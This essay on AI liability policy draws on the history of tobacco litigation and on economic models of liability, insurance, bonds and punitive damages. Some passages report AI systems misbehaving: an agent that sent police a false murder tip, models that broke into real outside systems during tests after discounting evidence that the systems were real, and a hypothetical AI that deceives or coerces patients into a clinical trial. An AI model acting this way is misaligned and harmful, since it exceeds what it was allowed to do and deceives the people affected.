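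A rough calculation shows how the companies could lose so little. Suppose they sell 24 billion packs a year at $2 each, with a profit of 40 cents a pack. If the government charges them 50 cents a pack and they add all of it to the price, the price rises by 25 percent. With an elasticity of demand of −0.4, sales fall by 10 percent, to 21.6 billion packs. The government collects $10.8 billion, all of it from smokers, and the companies lose the profit on 2.4 billion packs, which is just under $1 billion.

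The money also had little to do with the damage the states had sued over. In an article about Bulow's later work, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reports that he found no link between what each state received and its Medicaid costs. According to the article, the 1998 agreement cost smokers $4 to $5 or more per ten-pack carton. Smokers in each of Georgia, Kentucky, North Carolina and Virginia were paying over $100 million a year more than their state's budget received from the settlement.

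The settlement also addressed the risk that rivals outside it could undercut the companies paying this charge. States passed laws requiring companies that hadn't joined to put a similar amount per pack into escrow, and a state that failed to enforce its law risked losing part of its settlement payment. This gave the states a financial interest in the market share of the companies they had sued. Bulow and Klemperer (1998) wrote that the Resolution in effect helped the companies collude to raise prices, and called the November 1998 settlement "equally flawed".

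The settlement presumably reduced smoking a little by raising prices, and Bulow and Klemperer considered marketing restrictions sensible because young smokers weren't especially valuable to the companies. But they thought other taxes would have worked considerably better than the ones in the Resolution. Congress could have passed a tax decades earlier, without a lawsuit. In *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement*, a report for Congress, Gravelle (1998) pointed out that tobacco taxes burden people with lower incomes, and this burden was the same whether the charge was called a tax or damages.

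The litigation came much too late to deter harm effectively. The national settlement came 44 years after the first smoker's suit. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an executive in 1954 would have valued a dollar of damages in 1998 at about 12 cents, even if he had been certain of paying it. Customers ultimately paid most of the damages. The lawsuits also brought the companies' internal documents to light, which may have been their most valuable result.

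A settlement with AI companies could easily have the same result. If the largest developers settled the states' claims by promising to pay a fixed amount for every future token, they would pass most of the cost on to their customers, and the states would soon depend on the money. To punish past conduct, a court would have to set an amount that did not depend on future sales.

### AI's "Big Tobacco moment"

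In March 2026 Senator Ed Markey said that the technology industry's Big Tobacco moment had arrived. He was talking about social media companies, which juries had begun to find responsible for harm to young users. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) argues that the same legal methods now threaten AI companies. Stan puts the social media verdicts at $375 million, about 0.15 percent of the $246 billion in the tobacco settlements.

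On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its 83-page complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars. When Stan wrote a week later, the allegations were untested and more than 20 other suits against OpenAI were pending.

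Character.AI, which lets customers design and talk to their own chatbots, settled with families who blamed it for their children's suicides or self-harm. A settlement compensates the families but creates no precedent. In October the company filed for bankruptcy while it looked for a buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits were at most part of the cause. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), carried in Egypt Independent, describes a wave of similar claims against the company. How much the remaining families can recover now depends partly on what is left for creditors.

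These plaintiffs have some advantages over the smokers of the 1950s. A chatbot company usually has a record of the conversation, whereas nobody recorded each cigarette a smoker had. According to Stan, courts have also refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230. That law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot's text comes from the company's own product. But suicide usually has several causes, and a jury may find it hard to decide what would have happened without the chatbot.

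Florida sued only three and a half years after ChatGPT became public, while the first state to sue the tobacco industry did so 40 years after the first smoker sued. If courts act quickly, liability could still change how companies design the chatbots that lonely or suicidal people use. But the cases mostly concern harm to the user or to a few identifiable victims, so they give less guidance about a large cyberattack and almost none about losing control of a model.

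### Liability first or regulation first

Law scholars disagree about how far to rely on liability for those larger risks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants it at the centre. In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, he proposed strict liability for the dangers peculiar to advanced AI. A victim might never be able to prove negligence, because nobody has established what reasonable care in training such a model would be. Under strict liability, officials wouldn't need to know either. Developers would have to find the best precautions themselves. (Weil would also use punitive damages to reach harms too large to compensate.)

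In a 2024 Lawfare article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treated liability as a supplement to safety regulation, not a substitute for it. Ramakrishnan also gave regulation priority over liability in a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

For the gravest risks, it seems better for regulation to come before lawsuits, even if the developer could pay for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues' model showed that the prospect of paying may not deter a developer that underestimates the danger.

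Under liability law, a company also pays almost nothing for a near miss. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and tried to fill in American visa applications. Kahn reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that the applications were too incomplete to process. A court would find hardly any damage to compensate. A regulator could treat the incident as evidence of weak controls and require the company to fix them before a more capable agent did something worse.

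Weil's side does have a good answer to the separate question of what happens when the regulator is wrong or out of date. A developer that has satisfied every rule has no further reason to be careful unless it would also have to pay for an accident. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows formally why using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. The model assumes that the regulator can't tell which companies are most dangerous and that some of those that cause harm escape paying.

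Suppose there are equal numbers of ordinary and dangerous companies. Basic care costs $10 and extra care costs $20.

| | Expected harm with no care | With basic care | With extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | $40 | $12 | $8 |
| Dangerous company | $100 | $60 | $20 |

The combined cost of harm and care is lowest when ordinary companies take basic care and dangerous ones take extra care. Suppose victims recover only 30 percent of their losses on average. With liability alone, dangerous companies take extra care, because it costs them $26 ($20 for care and $6 in damages), compared with $28 for basic care. But ordinary companies take no care, because they would pay $12 in damages, compared with $13.60 for basic care ($10 for care and $3.60 in damages).

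Without liability, a regulator has to choose one rule for every company. Requiring extra care is better than requiring only basic care, which leaves the dangerous companies too careless, but it wastes $6 at each ordinary company. If companies are also liable, the regulator can require only basic care and the dangerous companies will choose extra care on their own, so each kind of company takes the right amount. A developer who objects to heavy regulation therefore has some reason to accept liability, since it allows lighter rules.

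The example works because 30 percent of the damages is still enough to make the dangerous companies take more than basic care. If victims could recover only 5 percent, those companies would take only basic care, and the regulator would have to require more.

### The politics of autumn 2026

The Trump administration has presented liability mainly as an alternative to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to run the White House's AI policy, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent also rejects the idea of the government as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). His worry is reasonable, since a developer could tell a jury that officials had approved its model. But Congress could solve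 that problem by stating in law that approval is no defence.

Existing law may be weaker than the administration suggests. The legal experts in Eastland's article doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are enough to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. Responsibility is also hard to divide, because both the developer and the business using an agent influence its behaviour. If a bank's agent damages another company's systems, the bank might blame the model and the developer might blame the bank's instructions.

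Critics say the administration is using liability as an argument against regulation, and its record partly supports them. President Trump has rejected new safeguards, and in September he accepted safety commitments from AI companies that he called "morally binding". But in October his AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage, or face unspecified consequences. This was effectively a rule, and Kahn calls it the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the AI companies.

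The task force's later advice on liability concerned the victims of attacks. It recommended that agencies give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report security flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). This would protect a hacked business from its regulator, but not an AI developer from a lawsuit. It might even help plaintiffs if more reports made it easier to trace attacks to particular models.

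Several members of Congress want to strengthen the law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have since introduced legislation on hacking by AI agents that includes civil and criminal liability for developers and operators, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

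Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Under the rule Hawley announced, a developer that was only careless might owe nothing. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also pointed out that some criminal laws on hacking require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

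Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Because third parties bear the external costs, the draft addresses the economic problem more directly than the suits by chatbot users do. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for catastrophic risks came out the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The two plans would complement each other in the way Shavell's model suggests.

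Other proposals are based on product liability or a general duty of care. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would require developers and the businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also override some state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has offered legislators model liability bills.

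Democrats at Hawley's hearing put more emphasis on compulsory safety standards. Hawley supports both liability and compulsory standards. Another bill of his, with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Support for liability therefore isn't always a way to avoid regulation. Whether the administration backs a law that makes developers easier to sue would be a fair test of its position.

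### Europe's new rules

The European Union has changed its liability law more than the United States has. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line, and the directive covers products put on the market after that date.

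The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Courts can order a company to disclose what it knows, and they can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Such a rule could have helped smokers before 1994, while the best evidence was still hidden in the companies' files. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which reduces the risk that strict liability would stop people from sharing useful models.

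The need to prove a defect still makes the rule weaker than pure strict liability. If a criminal misuses a model to do harm, a court may decide that the model worked as intended and therefore had no defect. A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may be common in AI cases, because developers don't fully understand their own models.

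The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It doesn't cover the losses of businesses and other organisations. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim against the developer, but the hospital would have to rely on other laws to recover the cost of repairing its computers. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

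## Harms larger than the injurer can pay

A court can't take more from a company than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that costs other people $100,000. He will be as careful as if the accident cost $30,000, because he loses everything either way. Liability therefore gives too little reason to be careful when the possible harm exceeds what the injurer could pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

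Suppose an AI developer with $10 billion in assets might cause an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. A $200 million precaution would cut the chance of the accident from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. This would reduce the expected harm to society by 0.05 percent of $1 trillion, or $500 million, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $5 million. It won't spend the $200 million, even if it is certain that a court would hold it liable for all the harm.

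Under strict liability, a developer needs at least $400 billion in assets for the $200 million precaution to be financially worthwhile, because the precaution only halves its 0.1 percent chance of losing them. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the precaution removes that chance entirely and $200 billion in assets is enough. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives injurers with few assets a stronger incentive to take care. For AI, that advantage depends on courts recognising the precaution as part of reasonable care.

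### A company worth $1.75 trillion

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. In theory, it could pay for the whole $1 trillion accident and would be willing to spend $200 million to halve the risk.

But a company can't pay victims with its market value, which reflects the profits investors expect and could collapse long before a trial. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that most of the assets of smaller AI companies are algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, who can easily leave because California doesn't enforce non-compete clauses. If a disaster reduced a $1.75 trillion company to $100 billion, victims with $1 trillion in losses would recover at most a tenth of that amount.

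This collapse hurts the victims more than it weakens the incentive to be careful. The shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion, $1.65 trillion of it in the market and the rest in court. Cutting the chance of that loss from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent is worth $875 million to them, so they would still want the precaution, mostly to protect their shares.

That incentive has a ceiling, however. If the accident would do $100 trillion of harm, the same reduction in risk is worth $50 billion to society but still only $875 million to the shareholders, so they would refuse to pay $1 billion for it. They would also have no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if it would bankrupt the company either way. Gabriel Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its maker.

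A high share price can also make caution more expensive. If a precaution delayed the next model and the company's share price fell 1 percent as a result, shareholders would lose $17.5 billion, twenty times what they would gain from the lower risk. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives the developer's owners no added reason to avoid causing human extinction, since no court would be left to hear the case, though they would still have a motive to protect their own lives.

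### Texas oil wells

The judgment-proof problem matters little unless companies respond to it. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) tested whether they do, using oil and gas producers in Texas, four-fifths of which had annual revenue below about $1.05 million. An old well can pollute groundwater unless someone plugs it. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and a producer could avoid that cost by going bankrupt.

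A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond, either by depositing assets with the regulator or by paying an insurer to guarantee the cleanup (Boomhower 2015, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*). Insurers charged more to producers with poor safety records or weak finances. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Since producers couldn't choose their renewal dates, Boomhower could compare the output of those that already had bonds with the output of those that didn't yet need them.

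The main effects, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, were large.

| Outcome | Change after the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry in a year | From about 10% to 16% |
| Output of the smallest four-fifths of producers | Down about 5% |
| Unplugged wells left by departing producers | From about 16 a month to 3 |
| Violations of water-protection rules per lease | Down 22 to 24% |
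| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down about 69% |

The environmental results are less secure than those for output, because they come mainly from comparing Texas before and after the change. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 percent. He also couldn't reliably match blowouts to particular companies. But the pattern of violations fits the theory. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, notes that violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, which could already afford to pay for their damage.

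The bonds didn't end the problem. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a later study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of wells in Texas and three other states. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, and those sold to small companies were especially likely to stay unplugged. Some sellers may be avoiding cleanup costs by selling to buyers who will never pay them, while others may be selling to companies that can run an old well more cheaply.

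### Parent companies and toxic waste

A large company can make part of itself judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, but until 1998 courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that couldn't. In some regions, a parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting plant itself.

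*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground. They also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to change their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment didn't noticeably change, so the extra waste seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where the parent's protection mattered most.

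These effects are modest, and the data have weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and Akey and Appel note that nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution. The pollution-preventing changes were already rare, appearing in about 5 percent of records. The Environmental Protection Agency may also have pursued fewer insolvent polluters after the ruling, which would have weakened the incentive further.

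An AI company could do the same by having a thinly funded subsidiary train or operate its riskiest models. A law that made the parent liable would close this gap, but it wouldn't help with harms too large for the parent to pay for.

### Compulsory insurance

People who can't pay for the harm they might do have little reason to insure against it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that his victims would otherwise bear. This is one argument for making insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

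Suppose the law required the AI developer to insure against the full $1 trillion. A fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. If the insurer could check whether the developer had taken the precaution, the developer would spend $200 million on it to save $500 million in premiums. If the insurer couldn't check, the premium would be the same either way, and the developer would take no care. That is worse than no insurance, because an uninsured developer has some reason to take care when it could lose its own $10 billion. Even then, the premium would discourage projects that weren't worth their risk.

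An insurer could easily check some AI precautions, such as whether the computers used for testing have internet access. It would be much harder for the insurer to judge how seriously a company's managers take a worrying test result. Shavell gives the similar example of a nuclear plant whose insurer may not be able to tell how well the operators are trained.

The bigger obstacle is the size of the harm. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion available to absorb losses. If the developer had $20 billion of insurance on top of its own $10 billion, the precaution would save the developer and its insurer a combined $15 million, still far less than the precaution costs.

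Insurers have also been trying to limit what they already cover. In late 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers or copyright violations. Few of these policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers had made the same mistake with cyberattacks in the 2010s and ended up covering losses they had never priced into their premiums. Trout reports that a growing number of insurers were adding AI exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

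Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If the limit is $5 million a claim, the insurer pays only $5 million in total for one data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits.

Trout nevertheless favours compulsory insurance for the leading developers, mainly for other reasons. He thinks insurers could correct founders' overconfidence, pay for safety research that no single company would fund, and protect the whole industry's reputation from one company's accident. The insurance would cover only catastrophes and would ideally come from a mutual insurer owned jointly by the developers. Trout would not let a developer use an insurer that it owned alone. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks,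 so he has an interest in the subject, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

A mutual insurer might well enforce better security than its members would choose on their own. But its members would be competitors with similar reasons to hurry, and they could also agree to enforce security requirements leniently.

### Bonds, minimum assets and pooled funds

A bond makes the developer put up the money in advance. This works for the cost of plugging an oil well but is far too expensive for a trillion-dollar harm. Under strict liability, the developer must have at least $400 billion at stake for the $200 million precaution to be worth its cost. If a bond of that size earned 5 percentage points less than the money could earn elsewhere, it would cost the developer $20 billion a year. Requiring the precaution directly would cost one-hundredth of that in the first year.

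The government could instead let a company train dangerous models only if it has enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may wrongly exclude some companies, because a company might be able to pay for the harm it can expect to cause but not for the worst case. In AI, the rule would limit the field to a few very large companies and exclude small developers, however careful they were.

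Nuclear power offers a model for sharing the cost. Under the Price–Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

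The fund compensates victims better than it deters accidents, because the operator that caused the accident contributes no more per reactor than the others. But it does give each operator a reason to care how its competitors behave. Suppose five AI developers each promised $100 billion. The precaution would save the developer taking it only $50 million in expected contributions but would save the group $250 million, so the other four would have a reason to insist on it or help pay for it. If each promised $50 billion, the group would save only $125 million and nobody would insist on it.

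AI developers may also be less able to keep such a promise. After a nuclear accident, people still need electricity, so most operators can keep earning the money they owe. After an AI disaster, governments might restrict every leading developer, and the fund's contributors could all lose value at once. The cap on payments also amounts to a subsidy, because the public bears any harm above it. The government limits this risk in nuclear power by licensing and inspecting every reactor, and an AI fund without similar supervision would be a much worse deal for the public.

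### Charging for the risk in advance

A government could avoid the question of who can pay after a disaster by charging for the risk beforehand. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed this for biological research. The paper was a response to a dispute over experiments on dangerous flu viruses. The experiments might help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but they might also start one.

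The proposal adds the expected harm to the cost of the research. If an experiment has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage, its expected harm is $10 million. A $2 million grant application would then count as a $12 million one, and the funder would decide whether the science was worth that much. A commission of experts could estimate the risk, or the government could require laboratories to buy liability insurance and let insurers price it. Either way, scientists would still judge the benefits, and nobody would have to put a dollar value on them.

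This is a corrective tax on risk, and it works even if the laboratory has no assets beyond its grant. Trout suggests something similar for AI disasters too large for private insurers. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums that reflect the danger. In the $1 trillion example, the premium would fall from $1 billion to $500 million if the developer took the precaution.

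The accuracy of the premium depends on the estimate of risk. For flu research, experts can study past laboratory accidents and pandemics, though their estimates still vary widely. There is no such record for the loss of control over an advanced AI system, so the premium would be subject to the same disagreement as a tax on releasing the model.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil proposes collecting the money from smaller accidents that a developer can afford to pay for. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would use them when an AI system causes a limited harm that reveals a much larger danger. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The court would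 make the developer pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system that would do this might have done something far worse.

Let *N* be the expected harm from disasters too large for any court to compensate. Let *c* be a plaintiff's losses divided by all the compensable harm the developer should have expected. Let *e* measure how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the larger danger, so that *e* is high if preventing such injuries would also make a disaster much less likely, and averages 1 across all the compensable harm. The plaintiff's punitive award is

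*N* × *c* × *e*.

In the running example, *N* is 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. Suppose the system also does $10 million of ordinary harm, half to people it deceives and half to customers through routine software faults. If *e* is 1.8 for the deception and 0.2 for the faults, the deceived people receive $900 million and the customers $100 million. Taking the precaution would halve *N* and save the developer $500 million, the same amount society gains.

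This works well because the ordinary harm is certain to happen. If the chance of any such harm were only one in ten, the award would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect. That would be $10 billion, the developer's entire assets, so the judgment-proof problem would begin to return. Weil suggests that a jury could estimate total compensable harm from what the system has done, but here that would make the award a tenth of the size needed.

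The jury would also have to estimate *N*. Weil proposes using tests that measure whether a model could cause a particular disaster and how likely it would be to do so. These tests could help the jury, but experts for the two sides might still disagree by a factor of 50. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in the example they are 100 times the compensation.

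Developers might also respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning signs "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He therefore wants the award to depend heavily on *e*. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) also accepts that the method fails for disasters that give no warning.

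### The incidents of 2026

Several warnings of roughly the kind Weil had in mind came in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

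As of early December, there appears to be no public lawsuit over these break-ins and no public estimate of the victims' losses. Courts normally award punitive damages only when a claim for actual harm succeeds, so a victim would first have to sue and prove harm. Responsibility should be easier to establish in such a suit than when a customer's AI agent does the damage, because the developer ran the test itself.

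This is a poor result for existing liability law, but it doesn't fully test Weil's proposal. His formula divides the award according to each victim's share of the harm, so a company that had spent $5,000 investigating a break-in could collect the full $1 billion if it was the only victim. That would give companies a strong reason to sue, but it would give developers an equally strong reason not to disclose a break-in that the victim hadn't noticed. A fine paid to the government wouldn't require a plaintiff, but developers would have the same reason to hide incidents.

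### Ordinary losses and extreme risks

In a 2026 article in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find a role for liability above the actual harm, but a more limited one than Weil's. They study products that people and AI control together, such as the self-driving vehicle in their working paper, *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024). The AI can cause ordinary accidents, and it may also create a risk so extreme that full liability is impractical.

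Making the producer pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage it from giving the AI too much control. This can benefit society even if it also reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both research and AI control if research makes the AI safer in general. It can't do so if producers can direct research specifically at the extreme risk, probably because such research prevents few ordinary accidents, so higher damages for those accidents do little to reward it. In that case, regulation that limits the risk can do better.

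A regulator who knew about the $200 million precaution against the $1 trillion accident could require it, whatever the developer's assets. The developer would still ignore nearly all of the remaining risk, a 0.05 percent chance of the accident, with an expected cost of $500 million. It might therefore go ahead with a project that wasn't worth that cost, unless the regulator could also stop the project.

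## Information, deception and industry influence

A regulator can require a precaution only after learning of the danger, and the product's maker usually learns of it first. Making companies share what they know can also reduce harm, because customers may then stop buying the product, victims may sue and voters may demand stricter rules.

A warning works best against harm that buyers do to themselves. It can change the choices of smokers who underestimate the damage to their health, without taxing those who would smoke anyway. But it gives smokers no selfish reason to protect other people's lungs. Likewise, telling users that a chatbot makes mistakes may help them, but it doesn't protect a hospital from a criminal who uses the chatbot to attack it.

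### What the warnings did

In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Average smokers had nine to ten times the risk of nonsmokers. Bailey (2004) recounts in *From "Informed Choice" to "Social Hygiene"* that New York State's cigarette tax revenue that February was 18 percent lower than a year earlier. Much of the effect soon faded, so national consumption per person fell only 3.5 percent between 1963 and 1964.

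The Federal Trade Commission wanted warnings on cigarette packs and advertisements. The tobacco industry lobbied heavily, and its supporters chaired a third of the committees in the House of Representatives. Congress instead passed a law in 1965 that required a small caution on the side of the pack. The law also barred states from requiring stronger labels and suspended the commission's power over advertisements for three years.

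A broadcasting rule seems to have reduced smoking more. From 1967, regulators required television and radio stations that ran cigarette advertisements to run free anti-smoking messages too, about one for every three advertisements. Consumption per person fell by 7 percent between 1967 and 1970. The tobacco companies then accepted a ban on broadcast advertising, knowing that it would also end the anti-smoking messages. The ban began in January 1971, and consumption rose slightly over the next two years.

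These estimates are uncertain because the measures were nationwide, leaving no unaffected states for comparison. *Studying the Effects of Alcohol Advertising on Consumption* reports that several studies all found that the anti-smoking messages reduced smoking. Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco* says that consumption in 1975 would have been 20 to 30 percent higher if earlier trends had continued. That figure depends on how much longer smoking would have kept spreading without the Surgeon General's report.

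There is even less evidence about picture warnings. DeCicca and colleagues note that countries often introduced them as part of wider campaigns, so researchers can't isolate their effect. In several experiments, the pictures caused fear or disgust but didn't clearly make people think smoking was riskier. *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* uses a model to project that 12.3 percent of adults in the United States would have smoked in 2022, instead of 13.6 percent, if the country had introduced picture warnings in 2012.

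### Limits on advertising

Public-health researchers generally believe that cigarette advertising persuades young people to start smoking. DeCicca and colleagues find little good evidence that advertising enlarges the market, and suspect that it mostly moves smokers between brands. If so, a ban can benefit the companies. Suppose two companies each spend $200 million a year taking customers from each other. A company that stopped alone would lose customers, but if a ban stops both, each keeps its customers and saves the money.

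Restrictions can also keep useful information from consumers. An e-cigarette company that says its product helps people quit smoking risks having the FDA regulate it as a medical device, so most advertisements don't mention quitting. One study found that a 10 percent increase in e-cigarette advertising raised e-cigarette sales by 0.8 percent and reduced cigarette sales by 0.2 percent. The effect on smoking is small, but it suggests that banning advertisements for the safer product could keep a few people smoking.

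### United States v. Philip Morris

The most thorough account of what cigarette companies knew comes from a lawsuit that the federal government filed in 1999 under a racketeering law. The trial lasted nine months and produced almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's decision on appeal, largely upheld her ruling and summarises the evidence.

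| Subject | What the companies knew | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | From the 1950s, increasingly, that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases | That this was an open question needing more research |
| Addiction | That nicotine is addictive, and how to design cigarettes to sustain the addiction | That smoking wasn't addictive and they didn't manipulate nicotine |
| Low-tar brands | By the early 1970s, that smokers inhaled more deeply or smoked more to make up the nicotine | That these brands were less harmful |
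| Second-hand smoke | That it endangered nonsmokers | That the evidence was doubtful |
| Young people | That their marketing targeted them | That it didn't |

The deception began in 1953, when the presidents of five competing tobacco companies met to plan a response to the cancer research and agreed not to advertise any brand as less risky than the others. Normally, a company with a safer product has a reason to say so, which also alerts customers to the danger of the other products. The agreement removed that source of information. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country, denying that anyone had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. They held that position for more than forty years.

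Kessler did not accept every charge. She found that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. She also imposed no injunction on one company, Liggett, which had admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer and had helped the government.

The penalty was light. The appeals court had ruled during the trial that the government couldn't use the racketeering law to take the companies' profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, and the appeals court held that free-speech law allows a court to order truthful statements as a remedy for fraud (Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*). After years of appeals, the corrections ran in 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*), more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

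### Are AI companies using the tobacco playbook?

Critics who accuse AI companies of following the "tobacco playbook" usually mean that the companies know their products do harm, deny it in public and pay for research that creates doubt.

AI companies know things about their models that outsiders don't. But the tobacco companies had evidence that their product was already killing customers, whereas nobody inside an AI company knows the chance of a catastrophe. The comparison is closer for harm to chatbot users, and the lawsuits over users' suicides may reveal what companies learned from their conversation records, and when.

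The claim that AI companies publicly deny harm is hard to reconcile with what their executives say about catastrophe. Several have warned for years that advanced AI could threaten humanity, and OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on their own industry's progress. No tobacco company president of the 1950s did anything comparable. Still, talking about a future disaster carries little legal risk and makes the product sound powerful, while admitting that a current product hurt a particular child could cost a company a great deal. A company could therefore speak openly about extinction while evading questions about harm from its chatbot. General statements of concern are also weak evidence of candor, since the tobacco industry's Frank Statement called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

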